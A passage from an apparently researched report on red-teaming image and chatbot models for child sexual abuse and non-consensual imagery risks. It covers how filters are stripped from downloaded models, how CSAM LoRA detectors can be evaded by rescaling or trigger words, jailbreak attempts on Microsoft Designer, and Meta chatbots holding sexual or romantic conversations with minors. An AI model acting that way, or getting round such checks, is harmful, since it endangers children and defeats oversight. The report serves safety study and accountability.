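Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, helped to write the final document. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, it uses a technique that suppresses abusive concepts in its own online generator, but it still relies on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful models after people upload them. The draft had recommended assessing models before hosting them.

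### Stability AI's 100% and 0%

The *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* from Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, covers April 2024 to April 2025. It says the company stress-tested all of its generative models for CSAM and related material and found problems in none of them. The tests used prompts about adult nudity and adult sexual activity as indicators.

The first figure is useful because it means that Stability AI didn't exempt any model from the test. The second is hard to interpret because the published summary omits the number of models, the number of prompts and the result that would have counted as a problem. Readers also can't tell whether any of the models drew naked adults. If they all refused or failed to, 0% is reasonably good evidence that they couldn't draw CSAM in the form tested. If some did and the testers decided that this wasn't a child-safety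 problem, the figure is very weak evidence.

Stability AI also had a UK police unit, the Online CSEA Covert Intelligence Team, test Stable Diffusion 3 before release, and the unit could not generate any CSAM. This is better evidence than the percentages because the police had relevant expertise and tried to produce actual CSAM. But the test covered only one model, and it is unclear from the summary how many attempts the unit made or whether it altered the model first.

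The company reports finding no CSAM in its training data either. It checked only a subset of the data against lists of known abuse images, so it can't rule out uncatalogued images or images in the rest of the data.

### After the download

Stability AI lets people download some of its models, and its test results apply only to the models as released. Anyone with the files can remove the filters and train a model further on pictures they choose. Within hours, they can change a model that legitimately passed the tests so much that the results no longer apply to it.

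This had already happened to Stability AI's early models. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a filter that users could easily switch off. It had trained the model on web data that contained pornography and some CSAM, and it reported no red teaming for sexual content. A month later, a new technique let users train the model to depict a particular person from a handful of photographs, and altered versions then became effective tools for making NCII. OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, but it kept the model on its own servers, filtered the training data, and checked requests and outputs. Researchers got some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of specific people at scale.

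Video models seem to be following the same pattern. Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for the names of ten downloadable video models. Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% of the hits in three forums for sexual content, compared with 24% in three general forums. On Civitai and an archive of it, however, its share was 8% among sexual models and 9% among other models. Search hits are a crude measure, and most of this content may involve neither real people nor children, but the hits do show that people were adapting the model for sexual use.

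Stability AI would have little chance of noticing, because it monitors its own service, not what people do on their own computers. That monitoring led to 13 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation during the year. Its openly released models also lack built-in provenance marks, which would identify a picture as AI-generated.

A developer of an open model could make its test more realistic by training the model further on legal adult images and seeing how quickly it regains the ability to make sexual images. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe such retraining attacks as a standard way to evaluate safety training. Stability AI's summary doesn't mention a retraining test. Kamachee and colleagues argue that careful training data and safeguards inside an open model still reduce harm by making misuse harder.

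### Auditing a model without an output

Users mostly share their alterations as LoRAs (short for "low-rank adaptation"), small files that specialise a base model in a subject or style. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024. Offenders also trade them. According to the British factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

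Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to check a LoRA without producing a picture. They call it Gaussian probing. Image generators of this type start from random noise and refine it into a picture over many steps. The auditor adds the LoRA to its base model and gives the model random noise with no prompt. During the steps, a program records the activity in chosen internal layers, and it never converts the result into an image. It repeats this with many samples of noise and averages the records:

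**Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)**

Here Δ is the LoRA, νⱼ is one of *m* samples of noise, *T* is the number of steps and Hₜ is the internal activity at step *t*. The result, Φ, is a list of numbers that summarises how the LoRA changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier then learns to use these summaries to distinguish harmful LoRAs from harmless ones.

An easier method would be to feed the LoRA's raw numbers to a classifier. The researchers found that this worked partly because the sexual LoRAs from Civitai tended to contain larger changes, so a classifier could succeed by measuring size alone. An offender could evade it by rescaling the file. The researchers tested this using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful LoRA above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Rescaling lowered the raw-number method's score from 0.920 to 0.832, while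 the score for Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

The researchers then tested real LoRAs that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held these files throughout, so the researchers never possessed them. The harmless and adult-pornography LoRAs came from Civitai. The last column, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest true miss rate compatible with no misses at 95% confidence.

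| Base model | CSAM LoRAs tested | CSAM LoRAs caught | Non-sexual LoRAs wrongly flagged as CSAM | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | 4% |

The WebWire press release calls this "100 percent accuracy", but it is 100% recall. The method caught every CSAM LoRA in the sample but also flagged some harmless ones. Suriyakumar and colleagues are more careful. They present the results as evidence that the groups are separable and do not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

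False alarms would matter on a large platform. If a site screened 100,000 FLUX LoRAs, of which 100 were specialised for CSAM and the rest were non-sexual, then at the measured rates the method would catch all 100 but also flag about 4,200 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the flagged files would be abusive. Staff couldn't check doubtful cases by generating images, because the method was designed to avoid doing that. The FLUX results might improve with more computation, since security and computing limits restricted the researchers to four noise samples per LoRA, compared with 512 for the other two models.

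The method also tests only whether someone trained a given LoRA directly on CSAM. It doesn't cover abilities that appear when a user combines several harmless-looking LoRAs or merges models. The researchers tested only one form of evasion, rescaling.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a method that needs less computation because it doesn't run the model. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the main direction in which a LoRA shifts the model's internal activity. It ignores the size of the shift, so rescaling the LoRA doesn't affect the result. On LoRAs trained on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, the detector distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. When the LoRAs produced what they had been trained on only in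 response to a secret trigger word, the overall AUROC fell to 0.83, although it stayed at 0.96 for children.

The method detected age well, but Africa and colleagues never tested it on a CSAM LoRA. It would also identify a LoRA trained on family photographs as one that depicts children. A platform would need to detect sexual content too and decide what the two results mean together, which is the same inference that Thorn's two-part test relies on. Africa and colleagues also found two more evasion techniques that worked moderately well, but withheld the details.

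Both methods help a platform that hosts other people's LoRAs much more than a company about to launch its own image generator. That company needs to know what its base model can do, which Suriyakumar and colleagues leave as an open question. Their classifier learned from around a thousand labelled LoRAs, but there are far fewer base models, and nobody has a reliable list of which ones can produce CSAM.

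## Who does the testing, and with what staff, time and authority

Red teaming includes deciding what to test, doing the testing and getting the failures fixed. Companies give this work to a central team, the staff who build the product, outside experts, specialist vendors or large groups of contractors, and some combine several of these. The choice affects how much the testers know about sexual abuse and how easily the company can ignore what they find.

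Much of this work is secret. In the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues write that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams and that companies have little incentive to disclose what they do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used interviews with 22 practitioners, partly because confidentiality made it hard to observe the work directly.

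### Testers inside the company

Microsoft has published an unusually full account of its central AI red team, which tests products that other parts of the company build. Bullwinkel and colleagues count more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or roughly 20 a year. The team starts from the harm a product could do and works back to the ways someone might cause it. It defines the categories of harmful content with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, while other teams run the standard benchmarks.

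The paper doesn't say how many testers the team has, how long an operation lasts or who can delay a release if the team finds something serious. Readers therefore can't tell whether 20 operations a year covered most of the products that needed testing or only a small share.

Testing also happens on a smaller scale within product development. Gillespie and colleagues write that the testers may belong to a responsible-AI group, the legal department or "trust and safety", the department that deals with abuse on a platform. People close to a product know its features well and may be able to get a simple fix made quickly. But they may also report to a manager who wants the product released on time. Salaried testers have some job security, but they may not be free to refuse a red-teaming request, and confidentiality agreements can stop them raising concerns publicly.

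Employees can also overlook harms that rarely happen to people like them. Gillespie and colleagues point out that social media companies that initially relied on their own staff often underestimated the harms women faced. A company that repeats this mistake is likely to be bad at testing for NCII, because most NCII victims are women and girls.

### Testers from outside

Outside experts can supply knowledge that a company lacks. OpenAI consulted more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, although most came from trust and safety or cybersecurity, according to Gillespie and colleagues. OpenAI chose the areas to test, first guessing where the risks were highest and then adjusting as results came in.

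Gillespie and colleagues write that companies often repay such experts with publicity, free use of the model or job opportunities rather than money. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own guidance calls for "fair compensation". Without pay, people who work with abused children or victims of NCII may be unable to spend weeks working for a large AI company.

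Small developers can hire a specialist vendor. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models and has about 50 employees, hired Alice to test for NCII and child-safety risks. Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) describes the work. Before safety training, early versions of the model were vulnerable to requests for explicit images and NCII. Alice's experts wrote hundreds of prompts by hand and agreed with Black Forest Labs on an acceptable level of risk. They tested in short bursts before major releases, often to tight deadlines, and gave their findings to the company, which used them to retrain the model.

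This is a marketing document, and it gives no failure rates from before or after the retraining. A vendor also has mixed incentives, because it wants the client to hire it again but sells more testing if models look unsafe. On the same page, Alice advertises its own benchmark, on which half the outputs from 14 image models were unsafe.

Vendor testing also can't control what happens after people download a model. The CSAM detection study described above included 74 LoRAs that offenders had built on FLUX.1-dev, a downloadable model from Black Forest Labs. Alice doesn't say whether it tested that model.

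Contractors provide many more testers. For an early model, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained online workers, who tried to make it behave badly and then judged its responses, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Platforms such as Outlier pay remote workers by the hour to write test prompts and grade answers, and Nieman Lab reports that the customers for this kind of work include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Meta also uses Covalen, an outsourcing firm in Dublin. About 500 people there check whether the output of Meta's AI models follows Meta's rules, and sometimes try to get past the safeguards against CSAM, according to WIRED's *‘It’s Undignified’* (2026).

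Volunteers have tested models too. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make large language models produce harmful content. The event brought in testers a company would never have hired, but it was a poor place to test for child sexual abuse content because some participants were children.

The table shows who has control under each arrangement, as far as the companies and researchers have disclosed it.

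| Who tests | Who sets the scope | Who sees the results | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team (Microsoft) | The red team, using categories defined with the Office of Responsible AI | The product team, which makes the fixes | Not disclosed |
| Product-level testers | Varies; often managers or developers | The product team and its managers | Managers; few details disclosed |
| Outside experts (OpenAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI, which publishes a summary | OpenAI; the person responsible is not disclosed |
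| Specialist vendor (Alice) | The vendor and client together | The client | The client; the person responsible is not disclosed |
| Contractors (Covalen, for Meta) | Not disclosed in detail | Covalen and Meta | Meta; the person responsible is not disclosed |

In each case, the company that wants to launch the product makes the final decision. Outside testers can refuse to work for it again, but confidentiality agreements often prevent them from making their concerns public. Contractors can also lose their jobs. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites media reports that workers improving Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic were fired after they complained about pay and conditions.

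### How many people, and for how long

Some of the few published team sizes come from China. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming there. Thirteen gave the size of their team, and ten of those teams had ten people or fewer. The smallest had four members, all part-time interns.

A large team may also put less thought into a test than its size suggests. The largest team, at a social media company, had 50 people, but one member described working in a group of four who each monitored a different list of forbidden keywords. They discussed only those words. A group working this way could easily miss a sexual conversation that contained none of the listed words.

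Companies say even less about time. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees mentioned pressure from his boss on the fifth day of a test, which must therefore have lasted at least five days. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli (2025) quotes a Guardian report about a contractor rating Google's AI output who had to finish each task within ten minutes and complete dozens a day. She was reviewing content rather than attacking a product, but a ten-minute limit would be far too short for testing abuse that develops over a long conversation.

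A company could publish the number of testers and how many days they worked, since neither figure would help an attacker. The section on Grok covers the size of xAI's safety team.

### Giving more of the work to software

Microsoft's red team says that the growing number of products made fully manual testing impractical. It built PyRIT, a free program for automated testing, which its staff now use heavily. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that AI models are good at simple judgements, such as whether a response contains explicit sexual content, but less reliable in specialised fields. The researchers think people should still choose the risks, design the attacks and judge how a response might affect someone.

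This division of labour makes sense for abuse testing, since software can recognise nudity but not consent.

Elsewhere, 11 of 15 red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on existing programs, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Microsoft may have done better because it built a tool for its own work. The models behind such tools have also improved a lot since these interviews.

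In 2025 Meta announced that it would use AI to assess the risks of new products and features, a job that human reviewers traditionally do. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, a critique from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that if Meta trained the system on its own past decisions, the system would learn to approve the kinds of products that Meta had approved before, including those that went on to cause harm. This argument is stronger than their claim that AI can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns, since current models can suggest abuse scenarios that a rushed reviewer wouldn't think of.

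Automating risk assessments can also affect abuse testing, because a company may use the assessments to decide which products to test. If the software wrongly rates a new photo feature as low risk, the feature may launch before anyone tests it for misuse.

Meta's suppliers are also losing staff. In April 2026 Covalen told workers that 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. One employee told WIRED that they were in effect training the AI to take their jobs. Eurofound, an EU agency, attributes the cuts to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers for content moderation. That doesn't establish that software will do the same work. Whether or not it does, Meta could lose people who have spent years learning how users try to get round its rules.

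### Meta's tests of its rivals

Covalen's contractors also tested other companies' products. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises a 2026 investigation by WIRED into a Meta project called Cannes. Hundreds of contractors created accounts for invented users under 18. They sent prompts and pictures to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters. They then copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active in April 2026.

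WIRED reviewed a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many written as if by a child in crisis. Hundreds dealt with suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more with eating disorders. At least 239, or about 6%, involved sex or romance. In one, a contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills.

Meta defended the project as "responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps make chatbots safe and age-appropriate. It said it doesn't train its models on the results of such comparisons. The documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with the replies, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*.

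None of the three rivals knew about the tests. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service. OpenAI, whose terms forbid unsolicited safety testing, said it was looking into them. Google said it hadn't approved the tests and couldn't tell from the available information whether they broke its rules. It added that Gemini's replies had followed its policies. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the prompts for WIRED. She said a long project using fake children's accounts went beyond what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation, and she worried that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive behaviour.

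Meta's account and its critics' account can both be true, although The Next Web concludes that they can't. Meta could have used the same spreadsheet to see where its own chatbot needed better safeguards and to compete with Google.

Posing as a child is also a sensible way to find out what a chatbot will tell a child. Meta's secrecy is harder to defend, because a rival's chatbot that gave dangerous advice to the imaginary 13-year-old could give the same advice to a real one, and Meta wouldn't have told the developer. The rivals' terms are a separate problem, because a ban on unsolicited safety testing could also deter a university or a children's charity.

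The project shows that Meta could pay for large-scale child-safety testing, so a shortage of testers is unlikely to explain the failures of its own chatbots, which a later section covers.

### When the tester's employer wants the product to pass

Ren and colleagues' interviews are a rare account of what happens after testers find something inconvenient. The participants included technology company staff, outside contractors and university researchers. They tested for many kinds of harm, and only some worked with sexual content.

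Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another tester's team found a way into the internal systems of a weather prediction product. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defending engineers had no way to fix the flaw. Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance.

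They use "inertia" for habits that keep a team from finding many faults. One participant said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places. A manager told another team not to bother with attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. Regression tests are meant to catch cases where that assumption is wrong.

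Some companies also aimed only to satisfy the regulator. Government agencies and monitoring firms gave one tester a list of four or five thousand sensitive keywords, and his job was to check whether the chatbot would produce them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in AI safety but was content to be "the second least".

Other risks stayed hidden until people used the product, because testers rarely studied its users. Psychologists helping a company design and test a therapy chatbot supplied standard questionnaires that worked well in a clinic, but some users found them confusing or upsetting when they came from a chatbot. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague. One said teenagers whose mental state the product might affect, and another said only the company's customers.

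Research on users would help a company protect a child who talks to its chatbot, but it would do less for someone whose classmate uploads her photograph to an image editor, because she may never have used the product. To find that risk, testers also need to talk to victims of non-consensual intimate imagery or the people who support them.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to US companies. The sample was small, and Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal introductions. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The government's keyword lists are specific to China's regulatory system. US companies face different rules, but they could treat the Thorn commitments in the same minimal way.

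Resistance to late findings probably extends beyond China, since redesigning a finished product is expensive anywhere and American managers can be just as keen to meet a launch date. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, largely ignored staff who objected to giving minors access to chatbots capable of sexual roleplay. This suggests that American staff can meet similar resistance, but neither source shows how common it is. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, which should help in both countries because changing a flawed design costs much less before the company has built the rest of the product around it.

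### The strain on testers

A content moderator looks at abuse that other people have made, but a red teamer may have to imagine being the abuser, write the request, keep the conversation going and record the result. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and argue that it can cause distress in ways that moderation doesn't. One contractor at Covalen told WIRED that, for a period, staff spent days on end pretending to be suicidal.

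Much of the evidence for this comes from other kinds of work. Pendse and colleagues cite research on US veterans, in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Typing a request into a chatbot is very different from killing a person, and a closer comparison is an experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text. This suggests that testers of image and video generators may need more protection than testers of chatbots.

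Pendse and colleagues describe interviews and press accounts in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But when Anthropic measured its testers' wellbeing, they generally felt positive about the work. Both findings can be true, because spending a few hours provoking a chatbot on various subjects is a different job from looking at sexual violence every day. Neither finding shows what share of people who test AI products for sexual abuse content suffer lasting harm.

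The burden can also fall unevenly. At one company in Ren and colleagues' study, men did most of the work on AI-generated pornography at first. Some said it affected their lives, including their sex lives, and left or moved to other work. Managers regarded women as more "stable" and gradually gave the work to them. Women may notice abuse that men miss, which is a reason to include them in the team but not to give them all the most disturbing material.

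Microsoft's team says testers need mental health support and the ability to stop when the material becomes too much. OpenAI's guidance recommends mental health resources and informed consent. Companies can extend these protections to contractors, but many contractors don't seem to get them. The Google rater in the Guardian report had no warning that her job would involve distressing content and was never asked to sign a consent form. At first she saw such material occasionally, and later she reviewed nothing else. She described anxiety and panic attacks, and said her employer offered no mental health support. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, also lists a lack of mental health protection among the problems of American data workers.

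Confidentiality can make the strain worse by preventing testers from talking to friends or family about their work. Some of Covalen's contractors also feared they might be breaking the law by generating or preserving abuse material while testing rival chatbots, according to The Next Web. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the prompts did not solicit CSAM or illegal obscenity, but contractors working through a spreadsheet could hardly be expected to know that.

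Automation can reduce the number of disturbing images people have to see, but people still have to see some of them. One of Ren and colleagues' participants compared this to a chicken-and-egg problem, because a company needs people to label many harmful pictures before it can build a program that recognises them.

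## What companies do with the results before launch

Once the testers have graded their findings, the company has to decide whether the product can launch. Few products get through a serious test without any failures, so the company must choose which failures it will accept and how many.

### From a finding to a decision

A company can make this decision more consistent by setting limits before it sees the results. The photo-editing app described earlier produced forbidden pictures for 40 of 1,000 abusive requests. Without a limit, a team that wants to launch can easily persuade itself that 4% is acceptable. The invented limits below show how severity can affect the decision.

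| Severity | Example | Limit for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An explicit picture of a recognisable person | No failures in 3,000 attempts |
| Serious | A recognisable person in underwear | Under 0.5% |
| Minor | A suggestive picture of an invented adult | Under 3% |

With these limits, the app would fail if even one of its 40 forbidden pictures was an explicit image of a recognisable person. Testers can also estimate the failure rate more precisely if they make more attempts. If they see no failures in 3,000 attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate on such requests is below about 0.1%. After 30 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

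If a product doesn't meet its limits, the company has five options. It can fix the problem and test again, which takes time. It can restrict the product, which is often quicker. OpenAI's ban on editing photographs of children is one example. It can delay the launch, although this helps only if the company uses the extra time to reduce the risk. It can cancel the product, which makes most sense when the harm comes from the product's main purpose. Or it can launch anyway, which may be reasonable if the remaining failures are minor but is much harder to justify if they include fake nudes of real people.

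Someone also has to accept the remaining risk for the company. The executive in charge of the product understands its benefits, but usually gains from a launch and is unlikely to be a victim of misuse. A head of safety with a veto would have the opposite bias, since nobody gets blamed for abuse that a cancelled product might have caused. A reasonable compromise is to agree on limits in advance and let a senior person outside the product team grant exceptions, with written reasons.

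### Shane Jones and Microsoft Designer

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company makes the model and another runs the product. Microsoft's image generator, Designer, used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. In late 2023, when Designer was already public, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager who wasn't on the red team, began testing it in his own time. He believed he had found a way around the safeguards and reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. In December he published an open letter asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did.

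In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on 4chan and X. One post reportedly received more than 47 million views before X removed it. The research firm Graphika traced the images to a 4chan community. Members of a Telegram group had also discussed how to make Microsoft's generator produce pornographic pictures of celebrities. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the images "alarming and terrible". Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but it strengthened its filtering of prompts.

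Jones then wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, saying that Microsoft had known about the weaknesses and the potential for abuse. Microsoft and OpenAI replied that they had investigated his report and that his technique did not get past their safety systems. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, complaining that Designer sometimes added sexualised women to pictures when users hadn't asked for them. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Designer until the safeguards improved. Microsoft didn't withdraw it, but within days it blocked several of the prompts he had criticised.

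Nobody has publicly shown that the Swift images depended on the weakness Jones reported, so it would be unfair to conclude that Microsoft could have prevented them by acting on his report. The companies' denials are also narrower than they sound, because a filter can work as designed and still miss a kind of harmful picture it was never trained to recognise.

Microsoft could have tightened the rules for pictures of real people in December without withdrawing Designer, and it strengthened its prompt filter quickly once the scandal broke. Blocking the prompts that Jones had publicised was a weaker response, because users can reword a prompt. Staff at X and xAI also gave warnings before the Grok scandal, which a later section covers.

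### Meta's decision to launch AI companions

Court documents from New Mexico show in more detail how Meta handled objections to its AI companions, chatbots that people can use for friendship or romance. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms and obtained internal emails and messages, which Reuters describes in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

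Meta released its AI companions in early 2024. That January, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18, which he didn't think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

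Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have accepted some of these concerns. In February, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. But according to the summary of a meeting that month, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots for users under 18. One of them said staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but the AI group's leaders had cited Zuckerberg's decision.

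Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said even the selected ones show that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages, so the evidence of his views is second-hand.

Stone is right about that, but the limits Zuckerberg reportedly wanted were much weaker than a ban on sexual or romantic conversations with minors. They allowed romantic conversations with any teenager, and perhaps explicit ones with older teenagers. Meta also failed to enforce them. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, and that some were overtly sexualised underage characters.

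Two of the most senior people responsible for child safety had identified the risk, and the chief executive apparently took part in the decision. More testing before launch would have given them better evidence, but a lack of evidence probably doesn't explain the decision.

### Rules that allowed romantic talk with children

Meta's written rules permitted some of this behaviour. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries an August 2025 Reuters investigation into "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

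The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to praise a child's attractiveness, and one example involved an eight-year-old. But they forbade descriptions that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The rules were stricter about images of a famous adult. The chatbot was to refuse outright if a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift completely naked. If the user asked for her topless and covering herself with her hands, it could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish. People had clearly thought about sexual requests in some detail, so it is harder to believe that the passages about children were a simple oversight.

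Stone said those passages were wrong and conflicted with Meta's policies, which prohibited content that sexualises children and sexual roleplay between adults and minors. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company declined to provide the revised document.

Rules like these can let a harmful product pass its test. Suppose testers pose as 13-year-olds in 1,000 conversations. The chatbot becomes sexually explicit in 10, is romantic without being explicit in 400, and behaves properly in the other 590.

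| Policy the graders use | Conversations that count as failures | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bans only explicit conversations with children | 10 | 1% |
| Bans romantic and explicit conversations with children | 410 | 41% |

The chatbot behaves the same way in both rows. A company using the first policy could honestly report a violation rate of 1%, and its engineers would have no reason to work on the 400 romantic conversations. They might even train the model to continue such conversations, since the policy allows them.

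In September 2025, US senator Edward Markey (2025) asked Meta whether its red teamers had access to the document and whether it was used in red teaming. The questions mattered because the same test could have had very different results depending on whether testers applied Meta's published policies or its internal rules.

### Meta's test of June 2025

Meta recorded some very high failure rates in an internal red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025, two months before Reuters published the rules. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, presented the failure rates at the trial in February 2026 as an expert witness for New Mexico.

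| Type of test scenario | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy said some of these conversations were so severe that he wouldn't want a user under 18 exposed to them. Stone responded that Meta's red team had found problems, so the company had not launched the product, and added, "That's the very reason we test products in the first place." This conflicts with McCoy's earlier testimony that the report showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed", unless they were describing different versions.

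Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) follows Meta's account in calling the product unreleased. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's engineering school, NYU Tandon, attributes the results to Meta's "AI chatbots" without distinguishing released from unreleased ones.

Meta's account is probably right about the version it tested. Stone's claim was specific, and the state had been able to request the product's internal records, so a false claim would have been risky. But he didn't name the product, and Meta already had other chatbots on the market. Besides the companions, it had AI Studio, a tool introduced in July 2024 that lets people build their own chatbots. The dispute at the trial was partly about that tool. McCoy may have been thinking of these live products, or the unreleased one may have shared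 a model or safeguards with them, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

The 66.8% figure therefore shouldn't be used as a failure rate for the chatbots teenagers were using in June 2025, or as evidence that those chatbots were safe. Stone's reply covered only the unreleased product, and The Wall Street Journal had found sexual roleplay in the live products two months earlier. According to MLex's *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, McCoy also testified that Meta had released chatbot features without proper testing. When a new version does this badly, the company should run the same prompts on the version people already use.

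Even for that product, the test doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations would have gone wrong, because red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause failures. If one in 1,000 real conversations resembled the child-exploitation prompts, and the product failed on those at the same rate as in the test and never on any others, about 668 conversations in every million would fail. If one in 100 resembled them, about 6,680 would. The test doesn't measure how common such conversations are. Ordinary users may also cause failures that the testers never tried to produce.

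However, Meta didn't need to know the exact number to decide against a launch. A product that fails two thirds of the time on child sexual exploitation offers hardly any protection against people who want to misuse it. The high failure rate is also unlikely to be due to chance. If 66.8% is a simple share of the prompts, rounded to one decimal place, the smallest test that could produce it has 184 prompts and 123 failures. Even then, the margin of error would be only about seven percentage points either way.

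The published figures don't show how severe each failure was, so a failure could be anything from a poorly worded refusal to a graphic sexual conversation. It's also unclear which rules the graders used. If they used the rules that Reuters later revealed, they would have counted some romantic conversations with children as passes, and the figures would understate how often the product failed.

If Meta did cancel the launch because of these results, the test worked as it should and the company deserves credit, even though the report later became evidence against it in court. Meta was much slower to protect teenagers using its existing companions. In January 2026, about seven months after the test report and two years after Sinha's objection, it announced that it was removing their access until a new version was ready.

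Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled against Meta in August 2026. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he noted that Meta had spent considerable time explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools, yet had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He considered harmful use of the chatbots "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". This is a strong argument, because a company that knows teenagers lie about their age can't reasonably assume they'll be truthful when it designs a chatbot test.

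A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised interactions with users under 18, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal.

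### ChatGPT's adult mode

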